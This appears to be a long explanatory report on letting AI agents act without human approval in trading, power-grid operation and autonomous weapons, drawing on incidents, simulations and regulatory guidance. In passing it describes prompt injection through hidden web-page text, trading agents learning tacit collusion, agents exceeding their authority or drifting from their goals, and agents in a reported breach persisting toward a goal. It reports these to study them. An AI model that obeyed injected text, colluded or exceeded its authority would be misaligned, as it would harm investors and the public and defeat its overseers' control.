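In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) uses a different model to reach a compatible conclusion, arguing that the danger depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how varied they are, how directly their decisions lead to trades, and how much supervisors can see. Gong measures only how share prices reacted to announcements about agents' abilities, so the paper doesn't test the theory of market-wide risk.

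### False news at machine speed

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House. The S&P 500 lost about $136 billion within minutes and recovered once people learned the report was false. Many traders blamed programs that scanned headlines for alarming words, although nobody established how much of the selling came from those programs.

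Trading agents could make this sort of accident less likely, because they could read the whole post, check other sources and perhaps recognise the hoax. But an agent reads far more material than a program scanning for keywords, which gives an attacker more ways to mislead it. For example, a web page could contain hidden text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. Large language models usually take seconds to process a story, which is slow compared with high-frequency trading but much faster than a person can read it and approve an order.

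### Collusion without an agreement

Trading agents could also do harm without causing a crash. They might learn to compete less with one another, which would raise their owners' profits at other investors' expense.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji used simulations to test this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). In each round, a few learning algorithms are given an asset's true value and decide how much of it to trade. Other simulated investors trade for reasons unrelated to that value, which adds noise, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the total demand. The algorithms can't communicate, and their instructions don't mention collusion.

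If the algorithms compete, they trade heavily on what they know, which moves the price close to the asset's true value and leaves little profit. If they all hold back, the price stays further from the true value and they all earn more. But each could earn even more by trading heavily while the others held back, so the restraint may not last.

The algorithms use Q-learning. For each situation and each possible order, an algorithm keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run profit. After trying an order, it updates the estimate to (1 − a) × Q + a × (profit + d × best next Q), where a sets how quickly it learns, d sets how much weight later profits get, and "best next Q" is the highest estimate available in the next round. The algorithm usually picks the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random, less often as training goes on.

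Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that the algorithms learned to trade less heavily and earned more than competition would allow. This happened in two ways. In the first, which arose when there was little noise and the market maker's prices did not track true values too closely, the algorithms learned to punish one another for trading heavily. When an unusual price showed that one had done so, the others traded heavily too, which cut everyone's profit for a while before they all held back again. Economists have long known that human cartels can work like this.

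With more noise, or with prices closer to true values, the cause was a flaw in how the algorithms learned. When a large order loses money through bad luck, the algorithm lowers its estimate of what such orders earn and then rarely tries them again, so the estimate is rarely corrected. After good luck, it repeats the order and soon learns that its estimate was too high. Luck affects large orders more, so the algorithms wrongly abandon more of them. Because they all share this flaw, they all place smaller orders, and each profits from the others doing so. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this "artificial stupidity".

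In both cases prices carried less information and the market became less liquid, so other investors paid more to trade. The simulations don't show that collusion is happening in real markets. Q-learning needs many rounds in a stable setting, whereas real traders face new rivals and changing conditions. Agents built on language models also learn differently. But in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that such agents quickly settled on prices above the competitive level when they set prices for competing firms in a simulated product market. That makes the concern more plausible, although selling products is different from trading shares.

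The International Monetary Fund has published a similar warning about securities markets in *Regulatory Considerations Regarding Accelerated Use of AI in Securities Markets*, a technical note by Lim, Singh and Stobo (2025). According to Digital Watch's *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets*, the note warns that trading agents could widen spreads, the gaps between buying and selling prices, without explicitly coordinating.

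Human approval would probably help least against collusion, because a supervisor would see a series of modest, profitable orders and have no reason to reject them. Competition law would also be hard to apply, since US and EU rules against cartels generally require some agreement or contact between firms, and these algorithms colluded without either.

### The controls that already exist

Several controls are meant to prevent a faulty program from causing a market crash. They apply to trading by AI agents, people and fixed automation.

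| Control | Who or what triggers it | How quickly | What it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | The broker's software | Before an order reaches the exchange | Orders above a set size, price or total |
| Kill function | Usually staff at the trading firm | At once, after someone decides to use it | The firm's waiting orders |
| Futures pause | The exchange's software | Almost at once | One contract, often for a few seconds |
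| Single-share pause in the US | The exchange's software | After 15 seconds at the edge of a price band | One share, for at least five minutes |
| US market-wide circuit breaker | A fall of 7%, 13% or 20% in the S&P 500 | As soon as the index reaches the threshold | All share trading, for 15 minutes or the rest of the day |

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted six months after the Flash Crash, requires US brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. A broker's software must reject orders that would exceed a customer's or the firm's preset credit or capital limits, and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks, so a customer's agent can't switch them off. Knight's violation of this rule led to the SEC's first case under it.

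A limit of this kind works only if it blocks the order. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered a basket worth $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the rest. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found that the trader could dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all the alerts in it. Neither a person nor an agent can dismiss a hard limit, but an agent could presumably dismiss a warning as easily as the trader did.

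Each pre-trade limit also covers only one broker's orders. If 20 agents at 20 brokers each sold $205 million of futures, every order might be within its limit, but together they would sell as much as the fund did on 6 May 2010. The fund's order was genuine and affordable, so it would probably have passed a credit check as well.

Under technical standards for MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, a firm that uses algorithms to trade must have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its waiting orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from. Its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem, and its compliance staff must always be able to reach someone with access to the kill function.

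The human decision to stop trading is the slow part. Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes trying to find the fault. An alert within five seconds helps only if people believe it and know what to do. A kill function also can't reverse completed trades. If Knight had used one after 20 minutes, the firm would have avoided further losses but still held billions of dollars of unwanted positions. Each firm also sees only its own trading, so it may not realise that its agent is selling alongside many others.

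Exchange halts are a broader safeguard because they respond to prices across a market. The five-second pause of 2010 is the best evidence that they can work. It required no human judgment and was long enough for buyers to return. The market-wide circuit breakers did not trigger that day because their lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index. Regulators later lowered the first threshold to 7% and switched to the S&P 500. They also introduced price bands for individual shares, usually 5% either side of the recent average price for large companies. The new market-wide breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

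A badly designed trading halt can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced circuit breakers that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Investors rushed to sell before the market closed, the breakers ended trading early on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended them. AI agents that could predict a halt might rush to sell in the same way, and faster.

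Price movements trigger trading halts whatever their cause, so a faulty model and genuine bad news can both set one off. Halts don't prevent losses that build up slowly or collusion, which may hardly move prices from one minute to the next. They also don't cover every market. Cryptocurrencies trade around the clock on many exchanges with no common circuit breaker, so an agent could keep trading there while the stock market was closed.

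Together these controls work fairly well against a single runaway agent at a competent broker, but less well against many agents that each stay within their limits, because nothing adds up their trades and stops them until prices move far enough to trigger a halt.

### What regulators said in 2026

The Bank of England has considered that gap most directly. In her speech in Sintra, Portugal, on 30 June, Breeden warned that agents responding similarly to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if they had drifted from their original goals. She asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to learn which features of agents cause herding. The simulations could also test whether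 agents can take public policy goals into account when they trade.

Breeden raised market-wide kill switches as a subject for research and did not say who would operate them. The headline of Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* could suggest a more advanced plan. She also expressed doubts about requiring human approval for every action an agent takes, which leaves room to require it for the largest trades.

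Even so, a news report carried by Euronext called the speech a potential shift, after years in which the Bank had insisted that existing rules were enough. In January, according to Computer Weekly, MPs on Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the Bank and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to possible serious harm.

The FCA is more optimistic. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, its chief executive, Rathi (2026), presented agents that trade and manage firms' cash as an opportunity, provided that accountability stays clear and people keep the right oversight. He said that legislation "will never keep up". The FCA is exploring using agents as a "first responder" to help it monitor wholesale markets, where it handles about a billion rows of data a day.

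*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) examined AI in retail finance for the FCA and judged the regulatory framework sound overall. It describes five roles for people, from operator, who uses AI as a tool, to observer, who watches while AI acts within set boundaries. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm, works well for the first three roles. It is harder to apply when people only approve an agent's actions, and harder still when they only observe, because an executive may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

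Mills is more worried about the financial system as a whole. Firms using similar models could all act the same way at once, and a fault in a widely used model could spread quickly between them. Customers' own agents might also move savings continuously in search of better rates, which could change how banks price their products. The review recommends that the FCA build AI tools to spot patterns no single firm can see. But these proposals are mostly about retail finance, and they don't set rules for agents on stock or futures exchanges.

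On 25 May, IOSCO, the international body for securities regulators, published non-binding guidance called *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026). It suggests questions and measures that national regulators can use when they inspect firms, and covers agents as well as older forms of AI. Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* quotes IOSCO's warning that "autonomy and control issues" may emerge as the technology develops. IOSCO's survey of its members found that only a few had tools to monitor trading in real time, so the others might learn about a Knight-style accident from the firm, the exchange or the news.

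In the US, the brokerage industry's own regulator, FINRA, has so far mostly collected information. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a note by Ruppert from early 2026, says firms are beginning to explore AI agents, including ones that devise trading strategies and carry out trades. It warns that agents could exceed their authority, that their reasoning may be hard to trace, and that a badly designed reward could lead them to harm investors or markets. The note creates no new rules but reminds firms that existing ones still apply when they use AI.

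Nobody appears to have published a count of the brokers that let AI agents trade in clients' accounts. At least one US broker, Alpaca, offers software that connects AI assistants to a customer's account and lets them place orders. Surveys of how many financial firms use agents cover much more than trading, and Mills reports that most of that use is limited in scope and overseen by humans. A regulator that wanted to restrict trading agents would first have to find out how many there are.

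None of these regulators has proposed a ban on unsupervised trading agents. Mills comes closest, writing that full autonomy "seems unlikely to sit well" with Britain's current rules or with what the public would accept. But none of the review's seven priority recommendations is a ban, and one is to build the foundations that would let agents handle more of people's money.

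## Can a power grid be run without machines acting alone?

Banning every machine that acts alone on a power grid would cause blackouts. Power stations have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use at every moment, because the wires store almost none, and fixed automation keeps that balance from one second to the next. An exchange can stop trading for five minutes while people work out what went wrong, but a grid operator can't pause a country's demand for electricity. Engineers in control rooms still make many of the slower decisions, and the debate about AI agents is mainly about whether to let them make those decisions instead.

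### Who acts, and how fast

When a tree falls on a high-voltage line, a protection relay trips the line's breaker, usually within about a tenth of a second. A person needs about twice as long just to react to a flash of light. If a person had to approve the trip first, the current could wreck equipment, and nearby generators could fall out of step with the rest of the grid.

Slower controls then deal with the consequences of losing the line or a power station.

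| Time scale | What acts | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protection relays | Disconnect a faulty line, transformer or generator | Choose the settings in advance |
| Seconds | Frequency response: controllers at power stations and batteries | Raise or lower output as the grid's frequency changes | Set the rules and keep enough reserve available |
| Seconds to minutes | Automatic generation control: a central computer | Sends generators new targets every few seconds to bring frequency back to normal | Watch, and suspend it if it misbehaves |
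| Minutes to hours | Dispatch: control-room engineers using software | Starts and stops power stations, reroutes power, cuts demand | Make or approve many of the decisions |

Machines already do part of the work in the bottom row. In large US electricity markets, software recalculates the cheapest mix of generation every five minutes and sends the results to power stations, while operators watch and can override it. *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, an article from the US research organisation RAND, reports that grid operators have also started using AI to monitor lines and isolate faults.

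### The first three seconds after a power station fails

Most large power stations generate electricity with heavy rotors that spin in step with one another. In Europe they keep the alternating current at 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). If a power station fails, the remaining rotors make up the shortfall from their own energy of motion and slow down, so the frequency falls. Its initial rate of change is:

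df/dt = f0·ΔP/(2HS)

Here df/dt is the change in frequency in Hz per second, and f0 is the normal frequency. ΔP is supply minus demand, so it is negative after a loss of supply. S is the combined rated power of the spinning generators. H, the inertia constant, is how many seconds the energy stored in the rotors could supply that rated power. The 2 appears because a rotor's energy depends on the square of its speed, so a 1% drop in speed releases about 2% of the energy.

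Suppose H is 4 seconds and a grid running at its full rated power suddenly loses 5% of its supply. The frequency changes by 50 × (−0.05)/(2 × 4), or about −0.31 Hz a second. If nothing responded, it would reach 49 Hz in about 3.2 seconds. At that frequency, grids in continental Europe start automatically disconnecting some customers to keep the rest supplied. With H at 2 seconds, the fall would take 1.6 seconds. Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines connect through electronics instead of rotors that spin in step with the grid, so H tends to fall as they replace older power stations.

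No engineer could notice a fall in grid frequency, identify the cause and approve a response in three seconds. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost power from an offshore wind farm and part of a gas-fired power station almost simultaneously. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, relays cut off about a million customers, and the rest of the country kept its power. Fixed rules also caused some of the disruption, because software on certain trains shut them down when the frequency dropped below 49 Hz, and technicians had to go out to restart some of them.

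A ban on all autonomous action is therefore impossible on a power grid. A ban that covered unsupervised AI agents but not fixed automation would apply mainly to decisions that take minutes or hours.

### August 2003: operators who didn't know

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout led to about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone. A joint US-Canadian government task force traced the cause to northern Ohio in its final report of April 2004.

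At 2:14 p.m., the alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working without alerting the operators. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of the utility's high-voltage lines touched trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated limit. The operators received no alarms, and they discounted a phone call from a neighbouring utility because it conflicted with their own screens.

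The regional coordinator might have warned them, but its program for estimating the condition of the grid was no longer running automatically. An analyst had switched off the automatic trigger to fix a data problem and then forgotten to switch it back on.

Just before 4:06, a relay wrongly registered a heavy load and low voltage as a short circuit and disconnected another major line. The failure then spread faster than anyone could follow, and more than 500 generating units shut down within minutes. The task force found that cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed could have prevented the wider blackout.

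FirstEnergy had an hour between the first of those line failures and the start of the rapid collapse. An agent comparing data from several companies might have helped by noticing in that time that the lines had failed. An automatic scheme to cut local demand when voltage fell could also have worked, and it would not have needed AI.

But the accident also began with software that failed silently, and the relay that set off the collapse was following its settings. An agent that relied on the same alarm system would have had no more information than the operators did. US reliability standards, which became mandatory after the blackout, now require operators to have a separate monitor that warns them when their alarm software fails. This cheap, fixed automation deals with that fault better than a learning agent would.

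### April 2025: 27 seconds

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* describes the blackout as the most serious event on the European grid in over two decades. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, published the final report of a 49-member expert panel on 20 March 2026. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators in Spain.

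The cascade started with high voltage, not low frequency. Generators and other equipment can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. If voltage rises too far, protective devices disconnect generators to prevent damage. Those generators then stop absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further and more generators disconnect.

According to the panel's factual report of October 2025, power on the grid began to oscillate half an hour before the blackout, and again about fifteen minutes later. Operators calmed the oscillations by reducing exports to France and connecting more lines in southern Spain, but these steps also raised the voltage. The main series of disconnections began at 12:32:57, and the whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24, 27 seconds later.

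A person approving each action would have been useless during those 27 seconds. Faster automatic voltage control might have prevented the cascade. Digital Substation reports that the panel wants more automation, but of a limited kind, including automatic detection of oscillations. In the preceding half hour, an agent might also have calculated how each measure against the oscillations would affect voltage and suggested a safer combination.

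The evidence against more automation is just as direct, because protective devices drove the cascade by following their settings. Many small solar installations also disconnected because of high voltage, which can happen even while voltage on the main grid is within acceptable limits, according to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*. Trading firms' automatic pauses had a similar effect in the Flash Crash.

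An agent would also have lacked some of the information it needed. The grid had too few high-speed sensors for investigators to reconstruct the oscillations fully, even with months to study them. Europe also had no earlier record of a blackout caused by this kind of voltage cascade, so an agent that learned from past accidents would have had no example to use.

Neither blackout involved AI agents, so they don't show how an agent would behave. But they do suggest that sensors, alarms and voltage control should be improved before an agent is added, because it would depend on all of them.

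### Learning agents on simulated grids

Most of the direct evidence on learning agents comes from simulations. Since 2019, the French grid operator RTE and its partners have run competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. Teams submit agents that try to keep a simulated grid running for days at a time, usually in five-minute steps.

At each step, the agent receives data on how much power each generator produces, how much customers use and how heavily each line is loaded. It can change generators' output, switch lines on or off, or rearrange the connections inside a substation to send power along different routes. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its load shifts to other lines. The run ends if the grid can no longer supply its customers.

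Rearranging substations is cheap, but even a small grid offers tens of thousands of possible switching actions at each step, and an action that reduces the load on a line now can cause problems an hour later. Many successful teams used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions in simulation and learns from the rewards. They usually combined it with ordinary programming. For example, an agent might do nothing until a line neared its limit, then simulate a short list of promising actions and choose the best.

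In one of the 2020 contests, the organisers added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning. *Learning to run a power network challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) reports the results on a scale where doing nothing scored 0 and surviving every test scored about 80. The winning agent, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored about 59. It also won on a larger grid with changing amounts of renewable power, but scored only about 26. These agents did clearly better than doing nothing, and still allowed blackouts that a real operator could not accept.

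*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021), by Marot, Donnot and colleagues, describes a later contest that tested whether an agent knows when to ask for help. The agent could alert a human operator before a situation it expected to handle badly, but each alarm used up some of the operator's limited attention budget. OpenAI's agents faced a similar problem during the Hugging Face breach, when they kept pursuing a goal they couldn't reach. The organisers saw the agents as assistants and didn't expect fully autonomous ones to run real grids any time soon, because grids must be so reliable.

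The simulations also leave out some of the dangers of real grids. They calculate a settled state at each step, so they don't reproduce a voltage cascade that lasts 27 seconds. The larger contest grid had 118 substations, while a national grid can have thousands, with faulty sensors and incomplete records. The agents could also learn from any number of simulated blackouts, which isn't possible on a real grid.

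Each of these agents was also the only operator on its grid. Real grids have many operators, and RAND researchers ran thousands of simulations in which some had AI and others didn't. As more operators gained AI, the grid as a whole began to perform worse. Those with AI chose from a much wider range of actions, and those without it struggled to interpret and respond to the unexpected moves. If real grids behave like this, a company could install an agent that works well on its own network but makes its neighbours' work harder. Requiring an engineer to approve the agent's actions wouldn't necessarily help, since she would mostly see her own company's part of the grid.

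### Language models in the control room

Researchers are now connecting language models to the programs that engineers already use. The models are unreliable at the exact calculations that grids require, so they pass these to standard software and interpret the results. In *GridMind*, Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) describe a system that lets an engineer ask in ordinary language what would happen if a line failed, then runs the analysis. It reached correct solutions on standard test grids with every language model they tried.

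*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond analysis to control. One agent plans actions to fix an overload or a voltage problem. Another tries the plan on a simulated copy of the grid and reverses steps that make the problem worse. The tests used networks with only a few dozen connection points. Checking a plan in simulation is sensible, but it works only if the simulation matches the real grid, and investigators of the 2025 blackout had trouble building an accurate simulation even after the event.

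Operators of real grids have been more cautious. *MIT Technology Review* reported in July 2025 that California's grid operator planned to pilot generative AI to read and sort reports of equipment outages. In Texas, ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as decision support, which makes recommendations but leaves decisions to operators. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time. Britain's system operator is working on AI for its control room under the name Project Volta, according to Yu's *Interim AI Adoption Plan* (2026). There seems to be no public record of a grid operator letting a language-model agent switch high-voltage equipment without a person's approval.

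Lack of time is a weaker objection to human approval here than it is for frequency response. FirstEnergy's staff had an hour, and the Spanish operators had half an hour after the first oscillations. An engineer can review a proposal in that time if her information is accurate and she isn't reviewing thirty others. Cases between these two timescales are harder, when several lines overload within a few minutes and each delay makes the next decision more difficult. Operators could prepare for some of these with fixed schemes that cut an agreed amount of demand, instead of letting an agent choose freely.

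Deciding who loses power also involves more than engineering. RAND warned that an AI might divert energy from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance. People in those homes may be the least able to cope with a cold night. That is a good reason to require human approval before an agent disconnects customers.

### What official guidance says about safety decisions

The most specific official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025. The US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote it with other US agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as substations and power plants. The document concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly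 should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and a model can invent plausible but false information.

The agencies use "safety" to mean preventing physical harm to people or property. Shutting down an overheating turbine is clearly a safety decision, while scheduling its next routine inspection usually isn't. Many grid decisions are harder to classify, and the agencies don't classify individual decisions. For example, cutting power to an industrial estate may protect a line from damage but endanger someone inside a factory.

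For other decisions, the agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop. They caution that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that AI can raise the risk of cascading failures by coupling actions more tightly. Charles Perrow had the same concern about complex systems. If an AI system performs badly, operators should be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control.

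They also recommend a design that makes some unsupervised actions impossible. The control network pushes data out to the AI system, which has no lasting connection back in. An agent outside that network could recommend opening a breaker but couldn't open it. An engineer would have to put the recommendation through the company's usual process for making changes.

This advice still allows AI that acts. The agencies note that some modern local controllers run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as balancing loads and keeping equipment in a known safe state, where it can remain without causing further harm. Their warning about safety decisions mainly concerns language models. Staff can return to manual control only if they still know how, so the agencies recommend training people to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate sensors. All of the guidance is voluntary.

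Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, is more permissive. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026, updated in May) recommends human oversight from the earliest stage and guardrails that keep physical systems in a safe state. However, its good practices don't forbid AI from making safety decisions. Its examples of AI in physical systems include controlling batteries and triggering extra power generation to keep the grid stable during a cyberattack. Ofgem also warns that a badly implemented system could shut equipment down unnecessarily and start a cascade of failures.

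Ofgem prefers to judge companies by results, arguing that it would be very difficult to write detailed rules covering every eventuality for a technology changing so quickly. That is a fair objection to regulating everything an agent might do, but regulators could write a narrow rule, such as requiring a person to approve any planned disconnection of customers, without predicting the agent's behaviour. Ofgem accepts that nobody can fully test or explain AI systems, and it expects much of the reliability to come from the people and equipment around them. At Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab October 2025* (2025), where energy companies discussed possible uses of AI with experts, participants stressed human oversight, audit trails and kill switches.

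The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets mandatory reliability standards for the grid, already requires the main grid operators to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold its certificate. A utility therefore couldn't leave an agent to run the control room alone. But the rule doesn't specify how much an agent may do under certified staff, who might approve every action or merely watch. NERC has also published a non-binding white paper on AI in real-time operations.

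Official interest in autonomy is growing in Britain. In December 2025, the government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* set the terms for an independent review and raised the prospect of "autonomous grids". Lucy Yu, the government's AI Champion for Clean Energy, led the review and published it in September 2026 as *AI deployment in electricity networks*. It recommends moving to AI-enabled operation and establishing clear governance as autonomy increases. Ofgem's *AI technical sandbox* describes a 12-month trial, planned to open in late autumn 2026, in which companies can test specific uses of AI in a controlled environment. Such a trial could include situations that the French competitions left out, such as faulty alarms, missing sensors and neighbouring operators who don't know what the agent will do next.

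## What are the arguments over letting machines choose and attack targets?

Russia and Ukraine have tested drones that reportedly choose their own targets. The main arguments about such weapons predate the war in Ukraine, which has started to provide evidence on some of them.

### Three military uses of AI

People debating military AI often don't distinguish between weapons that attack by themselves, software that recommends targets to people, and AI in nuclear command. A ban on unsupervised agents would affect each differently.

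A law restricting autonomous AI agents would apply most fully to autonomous weapons, since nobody approves the attack or can stop it. But it would not cover weapons that run on fixed automation, such as a naval mine that explodes when it senses a ship's magnetic field. A drone with trained image recognition is harder to classify. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the drone in the Zaporizhzhia strike as a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track certain objects, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă”*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* investigation. A manufacturer could argue that such a drone only matches shapes and so isn't an agent. A law that defined weapons by what they do would avoid that argument.

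The ban would barely affect software that recommends targets. OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* describes how Israel's Lavender and Habsora systems identified people and places to attack in Gaza, and how officers often had only seconds to accept or reject a suggestion. The ban would permit this, however little thought the officer gave it, because a human formally made each decision.

The ban would forbid an agent from launching a nuclear weapon by itself, which no government is known to allow. The Soviet Union came close with Perimeter, a system for passing on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders, but by most accounts it still relied on officers in a bunker. AI could more plausibly help detect an attack or advise a leader on how to respond, and the ban would allow both.

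### What investigators know about Zaporizhzhia

Some accounts say that the small Molniya drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 struck a petrol station. A more detailed one, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, says it failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. So although the onboard software may have chosen a target, it probably didn't choose these people, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have hit the same wall.

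The evidence that the drone was autonomous varies in strength.

| Claim | Evidence | Who has checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Russian drones of this type carried Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers | Wreckage of two other drones that did not explode | *New York Times* reporters photographed the modules, and Nvidia identified them |
| Nobody was steering the fatal drone | No antenna, and no radio signals from its group of about six | Ukrainian officials and investigators |
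| Its software could recognise and attack objects such as propane tanks | Unencrypted code and terrain images on the module | Ukrainian officials and experts |
| It was aiming at propane tanks when it crashed | An inference from the code and the drone's route | Nobody can check this directly |

The missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a preset route much as an airliner's autopilot does. Antena 3 reports the counterargument that a drone on a preset route would not need an Nvidia chip. But this drone used stored images of the terrain to stay on course, which could also require a capable computer. The code is therefore the best evidence that the drone selected targets, and the public knows of it only through Ukrainian accounts. Meduza's *NYT: A fully autonomous Russian AI drone* (2026) points out that the fatal drone's wreckage does not appear in the *New York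 Times* article.

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, as saying that, if the findings are confirmed, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

### Other evidence from the war

The evidence of autonomy may be stronger for another Russian drone, the V2U, which has been in combat since February 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured V2Us found no equipment for receiving an operator's commands, but enough computing power to recognise objects. The drones also appeared to select targets independently and to coordinate with one another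 using visual markings. CSIS also mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, so whether Zaporizhzhia was the first case depends on what counts as documented.

The same study shows how easy it is to overstate autonomy. The maker of Russia's Lancet drone credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, which suggested AI was guiding the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human pilot's. In 2025 a Ukrainian general said a new version of the Shahed drone "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer inside the drone shows that it could run such software, but not that it attacked anything without a human decision.

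The reported Ukrainian attack with ten autonomous drones near Bakhmut in 2024 has weaker support. The drones flew three to five kilometres towards the front, then switched to a mode in which they searched for people, vehicles and buildings to attack. The unit that launched them had no contact with them afterwards. Piloted drones it sent later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck. OKO.press reports that no footage shows the autonomous drones hitting either, and Kokhanovskyy, the drone maker who described the test, was not there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the story as unconfirmed in August.

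Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has acknowledged more recent tests of a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea. He said it targeted fuel depots and military equipment and that no civilians died.

More limited autonomy is far more common. By the spring of 2025, Ukraine's Bumblebee drones had flown more than 1,000 combat missions, according to UNIAN's *Мы создали монстра*, which summarises *New York Times* reporting. Drones of this generation can take off, navigate, recognise a target and pursue it by themselves. Usually a pilot picks the target and the software takes over for the last stretch, when jamming is most likely to cut the radio link. Such a drone may carry the same camera, computer and recognition software as a fully autonomous one, so inspectors would struggle to tell them apart from the outside.

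### Can a machine obey the laws of war?

The laws of war include three rules that critics think machines cannot follow reliably. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what they can to verify targets and spare civilians, and to call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

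All three depend on context. A camera may recognise a rifle, but the man holding it could be a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier trying to surrender. Proportionality is harder still to judge, because the value of destroying a truck depends on a commander's plans, which the drone doesn't have. Recognition software is also easy to confuse. Tom's Hardware reports that people in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the software. If sheeting can hide a civilian object from a drone, a similarly small change could presumably make one look like a target.

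The best-known reply came from the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that machines could eventually obey the law better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. It also feels no anger when a comrade dies. Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

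Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a component that checks every attack the robot is about to make. It permits the attack only if the robot's orders require it and no rule of war forbids it. But the governor relies on the robot's own assessment of the scene, so it could permit an attack on a farmer whom the robot has mistaken for a fighter. Arkin supported a moratorium until machines were good enough, and he did not claim that existing ones were.

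Whether a machine is good enough also depends on where it is used. Suppose its software recognises 99% of combatants and mistakes 1% of civilians for combatants. In a town with 100 combatants and 10,000 civilians, it would mark 99 combatants and 100 civilians for attack, so about half its targets would be civilians. On a stretch of front with 100 combatants and ten civilians, it would mark 99 combatants and, on average, 0.1 civilians. Using the software in the town would be indefensible, but at the front it might harm fewer civilians than artillery would. This is an argument for limiting where autonomous weapons may operate instead of banning them everywhere, although front lines move and civilians often stay behind.

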